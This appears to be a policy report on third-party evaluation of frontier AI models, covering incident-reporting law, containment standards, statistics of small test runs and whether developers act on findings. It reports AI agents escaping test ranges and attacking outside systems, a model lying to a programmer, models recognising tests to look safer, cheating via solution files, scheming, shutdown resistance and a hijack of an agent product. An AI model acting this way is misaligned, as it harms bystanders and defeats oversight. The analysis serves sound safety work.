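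The Code has the most useful rule on reporting. A developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and must name the victim as far as it can. Later reports must analyse the root cause. If the break-ins that Anthropic identified on 24 July counted as serious, a report would have been due by 29 July. But the Code doesn't require the developer or the Office to tell the victim. The five days also start only when the developer finds out. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions, and the Code doesn't require evaluators to be quicker.

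Illinois's 72-hour deadline is shorter, but it would rarely apply because the amendment defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Deception counts if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5 lied to a volunteer programmer and injured nobody, so its attack on his project would probably not qualify, and nor would the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

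Illinois law could cover containment indirectly, because large developers must comply with the framework they publish. If Anthropic put its rules for outside cyber tests in its framework, the yearly auditor would have to check them and the state could fine the company for ignoring them. But a developer can avoid the risk of a fine by leaving such rules out.

Illinois's definition of "deploying" a model also excludes lending it to an evaluator. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer would have to publish a full report before each pre-release test. But it also means the law's main disclosure duty doesn't apply when a developer gives an evaluator a version without safeguards, which may be the most dangerous one it has.

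A more basic problem is that these laws mostly regulate developers, while evaluators often control the test environment. Irregular built the ranges with the open connection, but the Illinois law places no duty on such a company unless it also trains frontier models. None of these laws apply to AISI, a British government body, and Britain has no equivalent statute. A law could cover both developers and evaluators by forbidding a developer to supply a model with reduced safeguards unless the evaluator has proved its containment and promised to report incidents within a day.

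### Who should write the technical standards?

Most of these laws rely on outside standards for their technical content. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 requires "widely recognized industry standards" where they exist. For containing an AI agent in a cyber range, the closest thing to such a standard is the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October.

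Legislatures could write the rules themselves. They can bind companies that would rather not take part, and they are the right body to decide whether a stranger should bear the risk of somebody else's test. But they are bad at setting details that change quickly. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code assumed that its safety duties would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, but they warned in a statement published with the European Commission's chapter that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models. A fixed list of approved sandbox settings would probably become outdated even faster.

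Government institutes can move faster: the American guidance appeared three months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. They also employ people who run such tests, and they own no shares in the developers. But their guidance is voluntary unless a law refers to it, and good staff are hard to find. The Code's chairs urged the EU to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. An institute that also evaluates models would be writing rules for its own work, which is awkward after AISI's incident.

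Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring together companies, governments and academics from many countries. A standard they agree on is more likely to work across borders and survive a change of government. But the process is slow, and European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the standards that support other parts of the AI Act. Attending years of meetings also costs money, so large companies can send people more easily than a small evaluator or a volunteer programmer can. This field also may not yet have enough settled practice to write down. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

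In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, which would test advanced models before release. Its members would know the technology better than anyone, and it could pay for good staff and update a rule within weeks of an incident.

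The obvious objection to a standards body funded by AI developers is that they would be writing the rules for checking themselves. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, is also funded by its members, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. A government agency must approve FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine or expel firms. An AI body that developers could leave at will would be closer to a trade association. FINRA also runs an arbitration service where customers can claim compensation from brokers. A similar service would help the owner of a small website that an AI agent has broken into, whose losses may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

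An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had a new state commission write both minimum and more advanced standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the agency instead mainly identifies standards that others have written, with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is cheaper and keeps the state from locking a bad method into law. But California will have little to adopt if nobody else writes a good containment standard, and the law doesn't reserve a place in the working groups for the people whom a badly contained test might harm.

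It would make sense to split the task, with legislatures setting the duties to contain, notify and compensate, along with penalties high enough to matter to a large company. A government institute could write and update the technical rules with advice from developers and evaluators. An industry body could do some of the daily checking if a public agency approved its rules and membership was compulsory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement to fix the deficiencies they find. Illinois's auditors will have to describe a developer's material deviations from the law and may recommend improvements, but the amendment doesn't require the developer to adopt them.

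## What do third-party evaluations show, and do they change what developers do?

A third-party evaluation is worth its cost and risk only if the result holds outside the test and somebody acts on it. Developers' reports understate how often researchers doubt that results hold outside the test, and there is little public evidence that anyone acts on the results.

### Why a result may not hold outside the test

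Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings where researchers tested the model.

Weak prompting is one reason an evaluation can underestimate a model's abilities. According to OpenAI, many earlier evaluations prompted a model the way a chatbot user would. A model that fails a hacking task in a single reply may succeed once it can run commands, read the error messages and try again, so a chatbot-style test can miss an ability that a patient attacker would find.

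The tasks may also be unrepresentative. A capture-the-flag exercise always contains a flag, whereas a real intruder doesn't know whether a network holds anything worth stealing. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes a related problem that economists first noticed in monetary policy. Once a measure matters, people work to improve the measure instead of the thing it stands for. A developer that trains its model on problems resembling a well-known test will get a higher score, but the model may be no better at anything else.

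Models that recognise tests cause a different kind of error. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests could appear harmless in an evaluation and behave differently once people use it. Gasser et al. add that models can detect an evaluation's purpose.

Weak prompting makes a model look less capable, and a model that recognises a test of its behaviour will probably behave better than usual, so both make it look safer than it is. Cheating and training on the test raise capability scores, which has the opposite effect, but an evaluator can't assume that the errors cancel out.

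Agents are even harder to test. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that each step from a model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation in the results.

### How much ten runs can show

When UK AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed the cyber range "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. This gives an estimated success rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%. Any true rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were below 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in ten attempts less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above 65%, three or fewer successes would be just as unlikely.

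| Result | Approximate 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

The same model completed AISI's other range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. The two intervals overlap too much to tell from these attempts alone which range is harder. The first row probably matters most for safety, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly a third, which would be very useful to a criminal who can keep trying.

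This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. In AISI's July test they weren't, because later agents found and used messages from an earlier one. The interval also covers only chance, so more runs would narrow it without correcting the error caused by a bad prompt.

How an evaluator combines repeated attempts can matter as much as the number of attempts. For example, a model might have a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt and get five attempts per task.

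| Scoring rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 30% |
| A task counts if any attempt succeeds | 83% |
| A task counts if most attempts succeed | 16% |

All three scores are correct. The 83% is most relevant to an attacker who can fail without being noticed, and the 16% to a business that needs a reliable tool. Readers can learn little from a report that gives a score without the scoring rule.

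### What the international guidance asks for

Ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, belong to the international network of government AI institutes. Its first guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, dates from July 2026 and deals with many of these errors. It asks evaluators to record or report:

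- why they ran the evaluation, what exactly it measures, and what it leaves out
- the model version, the company that served the model, and settings such as how much reasoning the model could do
- whether safeguards were on, the reason for that choice, and any jailbreaks they tried
- each change they made to the prompts and settings, including versions they discarded
- how they combined repeated attempts into a score
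- full logs of the model's work, and of any second model that graded it
- the statistical uncertainty, and any written signs that the model recognised the test

The last item has a limit that the guidance acknowledges: a model may recognise a test without writing that it does.

The Network also warns against tuning prompts on the tasks used for the final score. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts and reports the best result, that result will partly reflect luck. The Network suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70 to 80% of the set, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% for the final test.

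When a set is small, this leaves few tasks for the final score. Anthropic's cyber evaluations began with 40 challenges, so reserving a quarter would leave ten, and a result of 3 out of 10 would be as imprecise as the one above. The Network notes that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more. Repeated attempts at each task help measure the model's consistency, but they don't make ten tasks representative of hacking as a whole.

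Other recommendations would also help with containment. Models sometimes cheat by searching for answers online or finding solution files in the test environment, so the guidance advises evaluators to turn off internet access where it isn't essential. It also advises them to start with small runs and read the transcripts, which would help them notice early if an agent is accessing something it shouldn't. The guidance also recommends preregistration, which means choosing the experiments and drafting the report in advance, as AISI already does. This makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis later, though a rigid plan could stop evaluators from investigating a surprising result.

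The guidance's main weakness is its scope. It covers automated tests that evaluators take from others, mostly tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards or how models tend to behave, or explain how to design new tests or interpret results. The Network points out that many of the practices also apply to agents, but an evaluator building a cyber range would need to look elsewhere for much of the advice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will next work on further practices, particularly for agents.

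Three national institutes published advice alongside it. Singapore's institute explains how to test a complete AI system, not just the model inside it, in conditions that resemble real use. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible about methods, but for withholding dangerous biological or cyber data and details of jailbreaks. France's advises evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. Those are good questions for any evaluator, because some tests can't change a decision whatever the result.

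### Standards for testing and reporting

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a general framework for testing all kinds of AI systems. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. For example, a filter that blocks every query on a developer's list could pass verification but fail validation because real attackers word their queries differently.

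NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. It planned to publish a full draft for further comment, then send it to the American committee that proposes AI standards to the international bodies ISO and IEC. Those bodies could change the text or decline to take it up, and NIST would have no more control than any other contributor. The standard won't prescribe detailed methods, because NIST thinks they are changing too quickly. It might therefore define "validation" but not specify how many runs a cyber test needs. The Network's guidance relies heavily on the initial public draft of a separate, more practical NIST document, AI 800-2.

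For biology, the most developed reporting standard is STREAM, whose first version covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A report that follows it explains, among other things, what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how well people do on it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how bad the weaker ones were. STREAM is voluntary and covers only what a report discloses, so a developer could meet every item by thoroughly describing a test that was too easy.

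Readers also need to know who did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards also often lacked details of method. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classed 68% as internal. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly for different developers, and some were funded by the developers they were helping to evaluate. A system card that cites many tests may therefore contain little outside evidence.

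### How often companies respond

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026) is the most systematic attempt to find out whether third-party evaluations make a difference. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, picked out the findings, and looked for a public response to each serious one.

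| Stage of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 (14%) |
| Of those, findings without one | 154 (86%) |

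A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. The team also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced government policy in some documented way, but only one led to binding action.

The study recorded no response to 86% of serious findings, but companies may have acted on some of these in ways it doesn't count. A company may fix a jailbreak within hours and say nothing, to avoid drawing attention to the technique. It may also announce a general improvement to its filters without naming the evaluator who prompted it. The sample contains only published reports, so it also misses any flaw that an evaluator reported privately and the developer fixed before release.

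For companies to have acted on at least half of the 179 findings, they would need to have dealt with 65 of the 154 apparent failures (about 42%) without announcing it. Nobody outside the companies can rule that out. The public record can also overstate what companies fixed, because a company can announce a fix that doesn't work. Patricia Paskov, who directs standards at an AI verification institute, described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing, but the public record often includes the fix and no later test.

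The study's finding about evidence is better supported than any conclusion about what developers do. In most cases, outsiders can't tell whether a serious finding changed what a developer did. Casper and his colleagues compare AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and verifying the fixes.

### Three changes and one failure

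In 2025, the US institute CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse websites and use a computer on a user's behalf. The testers combined two software flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent. Their attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day. This case is nearly ideal because outside testers found specific flaws, the developer could fix them easily, and the public learned about both the flaws and the fix.

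Earlier that year, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. It is unclear how much Apollo's advice affected this outcome, because Anthropic's own staff had found related faults in early versions and the company might have kept training the model anyway.

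A more drastic change came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, which had launched only days earlier. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, the government cited national security and a particular technique. Anthropic denied that the technique was dangerous, said that rival models could do the same, and complained that it had seen almost none of the evidence. Access had evidently returned by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried to use Fable 5 to analyse the attack on its systems. It is unclear whether an outside evaluator discovered the technique, so the case is better evidence that governments can change a release than that evaluators can. It also suggests what happens when a finding has serious consequences and nobody neutral can check it.

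The failure concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. DeepSeek appears not to have announced a fix in response. Even if it had, it had already published the model's weights, so copies that people had downloaded would have kept the weakness. (CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, which gives DeepSeek a reason to distrust it, but testers elsewhere could check the result on their own copies.)

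These cases suggest that an outside finding is most likely to change something when it is precise, the fix is cheap and the developer still controls the model. Four cases can't establish that, especially since the evidence for two of the successes comes mainly from the developers themselves. If it's true, it would explain why evaluators can more easily point to software flaws that were fixed than to a release that was cancelled.

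### The sceptical case

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, a Brookings article from September 2026, is about how to make outside evaluations useful, and it appeared just after leading companies had promised to let outsiders in. Its title sums up one objection well, because an evaluator can have a desk, a company laptop and a building pass yet produce nothing that a customer or legislator could rely on. The company can meanwhile tell everyone that it hosts independent evaluators. Apollo Research's complaint about its narrow assignment at OpenAI shows how this might happen even to an evaluator that wants to look further.

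The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A 2024 study of 391 employers found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their software, so those without a published audit might have broken the law or considered themselves exempt. A company's silence is similarly hard to interpret in the Belfer Center's study.

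High-risk evaluations concentrate on biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, where a failure could be catastrophic, and neglect other harms. A biology evaluation that finds no problems does nothing to protect people whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects or a scammer deceives with a cloned voice. Testing biology is still worthwhile, since no single test can cover everything, but it is reasonable to object when a company presents such a result as showing that its product is safe.

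*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post from the campaign group ControlAI, goes further, arguing that evaluators aren't independent and that their work moves the burden of proof away from companies. The second argument is stronger than it may sound, as the earlier example shows. Suppose everyone agrees that a model is too dangerous to release if it can complete a certain attack more than 20% of the time, and it succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. The release would go ahead if an evaluator had to prove the model dangerous, because the true rate could be as low as 7%, but it would be blocked if the developer had to prove the model safe, because the rate could be as high as 65%.

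This argument is about the rule, though, and either rule needs tests, since a developer could hardly prove that its model was safe without them. The post's author also weakens the case slightly by saying that ControlAI now tends to use Palisade Research's report on models resisting shutdown. Palisade is an outside evaluator, and its work is evidently useful to campaigners even if developers ignore it.

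### Are flawed tests better than none?

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both obvious mistakes. Every evaluation is wrong in some way, but some are useful. People who dismissed evaluations have repeatedly been surprised by what models could do, and so have people who expected too much.

The cases support him on the discovery of specific faults. CAISI found a way into ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed an incident, which it found only while preparing material for METR. The prospect of an outside investigation made Anthropic look again.

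They support him less on problems that begin before outside evaluators are involved, such as the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model could also sabotage its successor inside the company long before a release, and that many risks depend on how staff monitor models and respond to warnings. Better tests of the final model, even with more runs, would not fix these problems.

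Comparing a test with no test at all also leaves out the harm a test can do, as the incidents at Irregular and AISI showed. A flawed set of biology questions can be worth running for a modest amount of information if the answers are kept secure. A cyber range with an open internet connection should provide much more information to justify running it, because it can harm people outside the test. An evaluator who expects to get only ten rushed attempts from such a range, and knows of no decision the results could change, should probably not run it.
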